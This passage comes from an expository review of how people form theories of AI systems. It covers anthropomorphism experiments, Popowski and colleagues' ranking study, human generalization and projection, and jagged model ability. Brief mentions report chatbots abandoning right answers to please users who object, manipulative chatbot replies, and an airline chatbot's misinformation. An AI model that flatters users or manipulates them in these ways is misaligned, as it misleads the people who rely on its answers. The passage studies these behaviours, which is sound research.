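Lin then looked for the same misconceptions in the AI policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on April 1, 2026. The policies' wording illustrated every misconception except the one about fine-tuning, but some of Lin's criticisms are stronger than others.

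The best example is SAGE and APS's statement that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This treats such thinking as something a system either has or lacks. Lin would ask instead which tasks are involved and how reliably a given system performs them. SAGE and APS also warn that models may reproduce large passages from existing sources. They do, but Lin argues that uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments are more common, and an author who checks only for copied passages would miss them.

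Both organizations caution that a model trained on material up to a certain date may have incomplete information about a topic. This is true of the model alone, but a product can search for newer material. Lin cites a test called FreshQA, on which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. The APA also warns that the organization running an AI tool will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that products differ in what they store and who can see it. The warning is still sensible for an author who doesn't know where the data go, although it would be wrong for a model running on the author's own computer.

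Lin's least convincing criticism is of an APS warning that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin says this encourages people to see models as mere text generators. But the APS claimed only that models can produce such content, which is true.

Better wording might not change much. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. AI-assisted writing continued to increase, authors rarely disclosed it, and its rate did not differ detectably between journals with and without a policy.

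### A person-like mind

People also explain AI systems by attributing thoughts and feelings to them, even when the systems produce pictures instead of conversation. *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (Di Lodovico, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about images generated by Stable Diffusion. Participants offered a wide range of theories and attributed various "mental states" to the model. Some developed a theory from the images, while others started with a theory and used it to explain the images.

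Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 45% said the interactions felt slightly human-like, 36% moderately and 5% completely, while 12% said not at all. But a conversation can feel human-like to someone who doesn't believe the chatbot has a mind. The sample also came from an online research panel, and an unusually high share, 93%, had used one of these systems, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey.

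The same person may switch between theories. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. They found that users alternated between treating a language model as a tool and as something like a person, depending on the risk they were trying to manage. Researchers who ask people only once whether chatbots have minds could miss this.

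People who think of models as person-like are right that models can hold a conversation and adapt to what someone tells them, but they are mistaken when they take a fluent or sympathetic style as evidence of knowledge or feeling. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with chatbots that gave false information. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that users were more likely to trust more conversational chatbots, even when their information was badly wrong.

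### Three videos about the same technology

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short video could change these beliefs. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Some participants watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

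The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Cognitive capacities were rated 5.00 compared with 4.47, and emotional capacities 2.15 compared with 1.62. Bodily capacities stayed close to the bottom of the scale in every group. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were drawing further conclusions. The effect was modest, though, and even the companion group gave emotional capacities low ratings. The companion group attributed more of a mind to the models but rated its trust in their output lower, at 4.31 compared with 4.77 in the tool group.

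In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the responses, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but the explanation mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

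The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Contradictions had a much larger effect than the video, with participants agreeing with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of inconsistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video showed a larger drop, from 87% to 57%.

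The machine video seems to have made people more cautious when a response contradicted itself, but not necessarily more accurate, because half of the self-contradictory responses gave the right answer. The experiment also used trivia questions with nothing at stake, immediately after a single video. Actual use may matter more than any message, since participants who had watched the companion or tool video rated cognitive capacities lower if they answered the trivia questions before giving the ratings.

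### Is it always a mistake to treat a model as an agent?

A theory that gives a language model beliefs and intentions might predict many cases correctly even if the model has neither, just as the valve theory of the thermostat does despite being false. The argument against treating a model as an agent is that it has no beliefs or intentions, so predictions based on them will be wrong. Lin accepts that models lack human-like understanding and unified beliefs or intentions, but it doesn't follow that the predictions will be wrong.

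The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a well-known case for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent. Chen and colleagues summarize his three ways of explaining a complex system: the physical stance explains its behavior by the mechanisms that cause it, the design stance by what the behavior is for, and the intentional stance by agency and intention. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the state of its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. The same shortcut is attractive for a language model, because nobody can work out its answer by going through the weights.

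Attributing desires or goals to a model often predicts its behavior. Ammari and colleagues note that chatbots tend to defer to users even when the users are wrong, so someone who thinks a chatbot wants to please will correctly expect it to abandon some right answers when a user objects. This prediction can succeed even if the chatbot has no such desire, because fine-tuning on people's judgments of which response is better can produce the same behavior if people prefer agreement. If software runs a model in a loop until a program passes its tests, "it is trying to pass the tests" is a better guide to what happens next than "it predicts the next token". Lin accepts that such a loop can function as a decision-making controller, and would still allow words like "belief" and "intention", but only for carefully specified functional roles. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants to predict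 what a model would do, so their experiments don't show which stance predicts best.

The intentional stance misleads when a prediction depends on something that people have and the model lacks. A person who promises a report in three weeks normally remembers the promise and works on it, and the user who came back for a progress update expected the same of a chatbot. A person with a settled opinion usually gives the same answer twice, but a model may give different answers because of random sampling or a small change in wording. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which students were alarmed when the same request produced different programs. People may also assume that a model finds the same tasks hard as they do, or that it can report its own reasons as a person would.

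People who take this stance can also mistake a malfunction for a decision. Ammari and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Amon Rapp and others on how people reacted to nonsensical output from ChatGPT. People with a background in computing or long experience of language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices took it for an autonomous act by the model, found it uncanny, and became more afraid of AI in general.

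A useful prediction of what a system will do does not establish who is responsible for it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people were shown examples of manipulative chatbot replies. Some held the model itself responsible, while others blamed the company, the developers or the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation its chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

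## When a wrong theory predicts well

A false theory can predict well if it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the real cause, and it fails when the two stop occurring together. One participant in the ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues always ranked the post with fewer words higher and matched the algorithm 87% of the time. The algorithm ignored length and scored each post by subtracting twenty times its retweets from its likes, then dividing the result by its views. The shorter of two posts in the experiment must usually have had the higher score, but that might not hold for later posts.

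### The mathematics of disagreement cases

Predictive accuracy can also be written in terms of disagreement cases. If D stands for the conditions, meaning the kinds of cases a person meets and how common each kind is, then

accuracy under D = 1 − P_D(T(x) ≠ S(x)),

where P_D(T(x) ≠ S(x)) is the probability that a case x from those conditions is a disagreement case. For a system that answers partly at random, as most chatbots do, this probability also has to allow for the same input getting different answers.

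Suppose an oven manufacturer uses software that moves customers' emails to the front of the queue if they report a hazard, such as a smell of gas. The supervisor of customer service thinks the software favors long emails. Frightened customers write at length and everyone else sends a line or two, so the supervisor correctly predicts what the software will do with 100 emails in a row. The company then lets customers dictate messages by phone. The supervisor's predictions start to fail, because people with minor questions ramble and some people with a gas leak say only a few words.

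| Message | Supervisor expects priority | Software gives priority | Per 100 emails, before | Per 100 dictated messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hazard | Yes | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Short, no hazard | No | No | 90 | 55 |
| Long, no hazard | Yes | No | 0 | 35 |
| Short, hazard | No | Yes | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows, the disagreement cases, make up 40% of the dictated messages, so the theory's accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The software works as before, but a supervisor who sees long messages left waiting could easily conclude that it has broken.

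After the first 100 predictions, the supervisor could be fairly sure that disagreement cases made up less than 3% of emails, provided that the 100 were a fair sample. If p is the true share of disagreement cases, the chance of meeting none in 100 emails is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. More generally, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

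That bound applies only to the old conditions. If the supervisor knew that no kind of message would become more than twice as common, the bound for the new conditions would be twice as high, about 6%. But the 100 emails don't show how the mix will change, and the new mix may include kinds of message that have never come up before. Even a run of 1,000 correct predictions, which would lower the bound for emails to 0.3%, would leave accuracy on the dictated messages at 60%.

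### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski and colleagues set out to explain when people arrive at a theory that predicts well. They propose that people can predict an algorithm's behavior if and only if the algorithm meets three criteria:

- **Available:** the concept behind it comes easily to mind. Likes qualify, because every post displays them, but the proportion of commas in a post does not.
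- **Compact:** people can treat what it does as one idea. Many people can think of likes, views and retweets together as "engagement", but a mixture of likes, toxicity and recency has no such unity.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A model that ranks posts by how caring they are fails this test if it often misjudges them. (This sense of the word has nothing to do with giving AI systems human values.)

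To test the proposal, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants online in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of the 25 algorithms. Participants studied a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter, six from the top eighth of their algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and could add more posts. They then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each question paired a post from the top of the ranking with one from the bottom. Finally, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked.

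Five of the algorithms met all three criteria, and participants predicted them correctly 85% of the time on average. For the other 20, the average was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the 20. Technical complexity made little difference. Participants could predict rankings in which a large language model had rated how factual each post sounded, but not a ranking that simply counted words such as "I" and "we".

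These results are good evidence that the three criteria matter in combination, but weaker evidence for "if and only if". The researchers decided by judgment which algorithms met which criteria, and they made some of the failing ones deliberately odd. One algorithm alternated between rewarding and penalizing good writing, depending on how many likes a post had. In an earlier version of the study, participants predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. The researchers left that ranking out of the final study, partly because it correlated with more familiar features. Rankings on real platforms may also correlate with familiar features.

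The experiment also left out much of what makes real feeds hard to predict. Participants spent one session of about 20 minutes with an algorithm that never changed, whereas people form theories of real feeds over weeks or months while platforms keep adjusting the algorithms. The posts were all political, and this similarity probably made rankings based on the text easier to recognize. None of the rankings was personalized, and few resembled those of an actual platform.

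### Right answers from wrong theories

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants (11%) described a theory that largely or completely matched their algorithm. Those with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the answers, so people had little trouble applying the right theory once they found it. Participants with a completely wrong theory averaged 55%. But about 100 participants (8%) got at least 80% right with a theory that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Two of them, whose algorithm ranked posts by counting first-person pronouns, scored almost perfectly by placing posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

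To see how this could happen, the researchers took pairs of posts that each algorithm ranked far apart and checked how often a more familiar feature would have ordered them the same way. The table lists the features that agreed with an algorithm at least 70% of the time.

| What the algorithm ranked by | What a wrong theory could use instead (share of pairs in the same order) |
|---|---|
| Likes | Replies, retweets or views (100% each) |
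| Writing quality | Low toxicity (85%), left-wing content (71%) |
| Ratio of likes, retweets and views | Retweets (82%), right-wing content (79%), replies (76%) |
| Factual presentation | Low toxicity (77%) |
| Focus on achievement | Low toxicity (76%) |
| Recency | Right-wing content (72%), views (71%), likes (70%) |

The first row is an extreme case. If a feed ranks by likes, someone who thinks it ranks by views is wrong, but the two theories gave the same answer for every pair in this row. Each pair compared a post with very many likes to one with very few, and the post with more likes also had more views. A person could answer thousands of such questions without learning which theory was true. Telling the theories apart would take a disagreement case, such as a post that many people saw but few liked.

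Popowski and colleagues also tested this mechanism by experiment. Participants in the earlier study had done unexpectedly well with an algorithm based on likes divided by views, but many had described theories unrelated to that ratio. In a simulation, those theories were enough to account for the high scores. The researchers then ran a second study with the same algorithm, changing only the mix of posts so that the features in those theories no longer correlated with the ratio, and participants' accuracy fell.

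### Patching a theory into vagueness

When a theory makes a wrong prediction, people often add to the theory instead of dropping it. More than 50 participants said they had done this during the practice questions. One first thought that newer posts came first, then got a few answers wrong and decided that engagement, and perhaps political content, also mattered. The additions were usually familiar features. Among participants whose algorithm did not use engagement, 44% thought that it did, and 19% wrongly believed that posting time played a part.

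Adding a feature can improve a theory, but very few of these participants said how their features combined. One thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Suppose one post is newer and the other has more views. The theory doesn't predict which ranks higher, so T(x) has no value and the pair can't be a disagreement case. Once the participant sees the correct order, they can credit whichever feature fits it. By contrast, "newest first, with views deciding between posts from the same day" predicts an order for nearly every pair, and any wrong prediction counts against it.

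Vague theories may survive because people don't fully believe them. Popowski and colleagues suggest that users keep several theories because they are unsure, and choose one afterwards to explain what they saw. Many participants with wrong theories said they were guessing, but the researchers also found people who were too confident in theories of this kind. This habit of keeping several theories would explain how Facebook users can hold theories about popularity, personal engagement and an all-seeing company at the same time. Together, these theories can explain almost any missing post, but users can't use them to predict which post will go missing next.

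### Is a wrong theory harmless if it works?

A person who predicts a system well may see no reason to care whether the theory behind the predictions is true. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All a user needs from a theory is correct predictions of what the system will do.
2. This theory has predicted correctly so far.
3. A theory that has predicted correctly so far will continue to do so.
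4. Therefore, it does no harm if the theory is wrong about how the system works.

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it was designed to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions. Economic theories often assume, for example, that companies calculate exactly how to maximize their profits, which real companies don't do.

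The best defense of the first premise is that no one needs to know the true mechanism. People can catch a ball without understanding general relativity. Popowski and colleagues point out that most people could predict whether a language model will classify a post as political, although nobody could trace the calculation through its hundreds of billions of weights. People also heated their homes with the help of the valve theory of the thermostat, which is false.

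*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* offers further support. It describes how people have passed on ways of preparing manioc, a root crop, for generations without understanding the reason for each step. It also cites an experiment in which students took turns moving weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels improved from one student to the next without the students understanding them any better.

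Other researchers dispute how much this evidence shows. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that another study with the same experimental framework found that understanding did help people improve the technology. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the participants had all learned basic physics at school, so they had some causal knowledge. These objections matter for theories of human evolution, but they barely weaken the first premise, because a user can get by with partial understanding even if some understanding is necessary.

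The first premise is still too narrow, because users often need more than a prediction of the output. A doctor may be able to predict a diagnostic model's answer without knowing whether it is right. Popowski and colleagues accept that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of a system's internal workings, which their account does not cover.

The second premise, that the theory has predicted correctly so far, can be true just because the theory has kept a person from trying disagreement cases. In the wheel experiment, some students received a written theory from the student before them. Those whose theory mentioned only one of the two factors that determined the wheel's speed mostly built wheels that fit the theory, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had received no theory.

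The argument fails at the third premise when conditions change. Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, compares Friedman's reasoning to that of someone buying a used car. A good car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, so the buyer concludes that only a test drive matters and there is no point in looking at the engine. This would be right if the test drive covered every journey the car will make, but it covers only a small sample, and a mechanic who looks at the engine can learn something about the rest. Hausman adds that a long record of trouble-free driving makes the inspection less important, but that inspecting the engine is still sensible if the car breaks down or the owner wants to use it in a new way.

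A defender can repair the premise with an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. In *Problems of Methodology*, Simon (1963) asks why physicists may assume a perfect vacuum when economists may not assume whatever they like. He answers that conclusions drawn from a false assumption are approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to it. Galileo could assume a vacuum because air resistance sometimes makes little difference. The premise then becomes that a successful theory will keep predicting correctly while conditions stay close to those in which it succeeded. This is much more plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that a wrong theory is harmless in familiar conditions.

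That conclusion is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether conditions are still familiar. Which changes matter depends on what the system responds to, and a wrong theory is mistaken about that. The oven company's supervisor would see no problem with dictated messages, since the theory already covers both long and short messages. The supervisor might worry if customers started writing shorter emails about gas leaks, although this would make no difference to the software.

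### How much of the mechanism does a person need to know?

Knowing how a device works helps people do things with it that nobody has taught them. Kieras's *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* describes experiments with a simple control panel. Participants who first studied a diagram of the device and a few pages of explanation learned to operate it, and worked out procedures for themselves, much more efficiently than those who hadn't.

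Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved more generally that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model if it makes good decisions across a large enough range of changed conditions. Such a model gives the effects of changing each relevant variable. In their setting, an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Conditions change through interventions on variables, such as fixing a variable's value or adding noise to it. The agent's regret, written δ, is the gap between its expected score and the best it could have achieved.

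The proof uses the agent's decisions to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. It combines interventions in different proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent's best decision switches. Those switching points contain enough information for the reconstruction, which is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ. The result holds for almost all decision problems in which the best decision depends on the conditions and the decision does not change the conditions that determine the score.

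Consistent decisions alone would not be enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025) contrasts results of this kind with a theorem by Leonard Savage, who showed that someone whose choices follow certain rules of rationality behaves as if guided by a definite set of beliefs and goals. Those beliefs don't have to match the world, so the supervisor could act consistently on the theory about long emails even if it were wrong.

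Guessing what a system will do can fit Richens and Everitt's setting, because the guess doesn't normally affect the system. But their theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions under every mixture of a very large set of interventions, and in the idealized case the agent also knows which change has occurred. No user faces so many changes, so the theorem doesn't imply that a person coping with one or two needs a complete causal model. The model can also be coarse, with variables such as "mentions a hazard" instead of individual weights. To predict what will happen to the dictated messages, the supervisor only needs to know that mentioning a hazard affects the outcome and length doesn't.

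## How people extend what they have seen to new tasks

Someone who has seen a chatbot write ten good letters and now wants it to check a contract has to guess how well it will do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model succeed or fail on one question changes people's beliefs about how it will do on another. The function b(x | x′, f) is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to x′.

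These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because people decide what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues define performance on the questions people choose to give a model as

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x).

The sum runs over all possible questions. The term h(x | f) is the share of a person's requests to model f that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, has the same mix for every model, but in practice the mix depends on the model, since people tend to ask each model questions they think it can answer.

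### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A person who tries the weaker model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. The same person sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question.

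| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Score on all 300 | Score on what it is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 100 right | 0 right | 0 right | 33% | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Stronger model | 100 right | 0 right | 100 right | 67% | 200 of 300 (67%) |

If a stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does, it can't score lower on any fixed test. Vafa and colleagues prove that it can score lower when people choose the questions. For any two such models, some way of choosing questions puts the weaker one ahead, as long as neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. Only experiments can show how often people choose questions in such a way.

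The percentages also don't show that the stronger model produces twice as many right answers. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, the stronger model is worth 200 − 100c to this person and the weaker one is worth 100. The stronger model is therefore the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is plausible for medical advice but not for birthday party ideas.

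### 18,972 judgments about what a model can do

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how people generalize, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, and logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model.

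In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs left people's beliefs unchanged. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, gives people little reason to change their minds about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and used a small language model, BERT, to pick pairs that were more likely to change beliefs. They collected 18,972 judgments.

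People's generalizations were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a simpler method that used only whether the model's first answer was right reached 60%. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained mostly on pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the difference matches a pattern in the survey. If a model fails a basic question about color, people doubt that it can do advanced chemistry, but a right answer to the color question has little effect on what they expect.

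Some of these generalizations were wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly track which positions players held in a soccer match, people became more confident that it could answer another question of the same kind. The model got the second question wrong, even though the wording was almost the same.

Vafa and colleagues then compared how well eight models' results matched people's expectations, using 500 pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. A model scored well if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. For a user willing to rely on a model that is more than 50% likely to be correct, right and wrong answers counted equally, and GPT-4 came first with 0.569 out of 1. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379,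 and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first with 0.392.

This reversal is the study's best-known result, but it is small. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong. BERT predicted that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they got wrong, and GPT-4 scored worse because its figure was a point or two higher. A user who needed to be 99% sure would not rely on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, so the score measures misplaced confidence in general, not the number of errors such a user would suffer. The comparison also mostly leaves out the fact that GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong.

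### Human projection

Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalize but did not explain why they generalize that way. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes an explanation called human projection. People assume that what is hard, easy or similar for a person is also hard, easy or similar for an AI system.

Their account has two parts. The first, the ability model, is a common way of judging people. In this model, a person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each problem has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A success is more informative about ability if the problem was hard, and a failure is more informative if the problem was easy.

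Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student 90% and 20%. The teacher should then update as follows:

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Solves an easy problem | 52% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
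| Fails an easy problem | 17% |

The second part of the account is projection itself. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). With any projection at all, people should apply the teacher's reasoning to a machine for which it may not hold. Dreyfuss and Raux derive two predictions. People will expect AI to do worse on problems that people find harder. And, after seeing AI attempt one problem, they will think better of it if that problem was hard for people, whether it succeeded or failed.

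The ability model can also explain why most pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues left people's beliefs unchanged. If people assume a separate ability for each subject, they will treat a success in mathematics as some evidence of ability in physics but hardly any evidence of ability in literature.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested both predictions with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, but its errors were unrelated to how difficult the problems were for humans. It failed about a fifth of both the easiest and the hardest problems.

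In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person, with a small payment for accuracy. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%. The averages alone would therefore make their understanding of ChatGPT look better than it was.

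The second prediction also held. People's expectations of ChatGPT rose by about 13 percentage points more when it solved a problem that was 80 points harder for humans, and fell by about 5 points more when it failed one that was 68 points easier. Neither reaction was justified, because success on a hard problem was no better a sign of ChatGPT's ability than success on an easy one.

As problems got harder, participants' expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their expectations of a person. This could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or it may just reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics. The second explanation fits the finding that the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people showed nearly the same slope as those judging ChatGPT.

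### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Projection can survive a great deal of evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that has easy and hard problems to solve and can give each kind to people or to AI. In their experiment, people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solves 66% of both. The best arrangement is to give AI the hard problems and people the easy ones. A firm that fully projects will not stay with that arrangement:

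- If it uses AI only for hard problems, it sees 66% where people manage 23% and concludes that AI has more ability. A more able solver should be at least as good at everything, so the firm gives it the easy problems too.
- If it uses AI only for easy problems, it sees 66% where people manage 78%. It concludes that AI has less ability and stops using it altogether.
- If it uses AI for everything, it has to explain both results with one level of ability. The large lead on hard problems can outweigh the smaller deficit on easy ones, and the firm then carries on.
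- If it doesn't use AI at all, it gets no evidence that could change its mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under full projection, using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never a stable outcome. Using it for neither is always stable, and using it for both is stable if its combined results are good enough.

They then had participants assign 60 problems, half easy and half hard, to either a person or an AI. After each choice, participants learned whether the answer was right. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a name and a human-like logo. For another 58, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to a human being.

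In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice, AI for hard problems only, was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. The loss from choosing AI for everything was fairly small, since AI alone would solve 13.2 of 20 problems on average and the best combination would solve 14.4.

The groups were small, and the framing also lowered people's expectations of the AI, although the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for that. In an earlier sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard, and the researchers labeled the problems more clearly the second time. The results also suggest that most people do not project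 fully, because a majority in both groups settled on the mixed arrangement that a fully projecting person would abandon.

### Two useless answers about a car seat

People can project human ideas of similarity onto AI, as well as human ideas of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. If someone asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

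The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents judged both answers equally useless, but one answer reflected a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further after unreasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones.

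Within three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw unreasonable mistakes (about 6 people) had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15 people). With so few users, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs. The experiment is still useful as an example of projection making people too pessimistic. Dewey was accurate most of the time, and a strange mistake was no better evidence against it than an ordinary one.

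### Errors on tasks that people think are safe

How hard people find a task did not predict ChatGPT's performance on school mathematics, but it can predict how models perform elsewhere. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They gave each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. In nearly every case, models did worse on items with higher scores.

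The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues tested additions with numbers of one to 100 digits, a far wider range than a school test covers, and a link between difficulty and errors is easier to see over a wide range. People who rely on projection will therefore often be right, but they go wrong when they assume that a system that makes fewer errors on easier tasks will make none.

Zhou and colleagues found that models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92", but succeed when the same sum appeared as "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer. They tended to give a plausible wrong answer where an early model had produced something that was obviously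 not an answer.

People might make up for models' errors on easy items by catching them, so the researchers asked participants to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams, which are simple to check, but they accepted wrong answers more often on the other items. Someone who checks only the answers to hard questions would miss the errors on easy ones, and this experiment suggests that many people would miss some of them even if they checked those answers too.

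### Consultants on both sides of the boundary

A model's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when professionals can't see where such a boundary lies. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, while others had GPT-4, with or without a short introduction to writing prompts.

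Consultants who used GPT-4 on a set of 18 tasks within its abilities completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Another task looked about as difficult, but the researchers had picked it because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The task, a business case, required combining spreadsheet figures with information from interviews. According to a summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. On average, having GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

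The consultants were skilled and the work was familiar, but that was not enough to protect them. The experiment doesn't show that projection misled them, though, because they did not predict how GPT-4 would do. Some may have accepted its answer because it was convincing or because checking took time. The results also don't show how often consultants meet such tasks, since the researchers chose this one for its effect.

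### Gans's model of uneven ability

A person can also misjudge a model without projecting anything onto it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats uneven ability as a problem of missing information, where the user knows how good a model is on average but not how good it is at the task at hand.

Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer correctly, and between them it has to fill in the answer from its neighbors, which is riskier the longer the span. Suppose spans of 2 meters and 8 meters alternate. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span they experience is

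0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 meters might wrongly trust the bridge after hearing the average.

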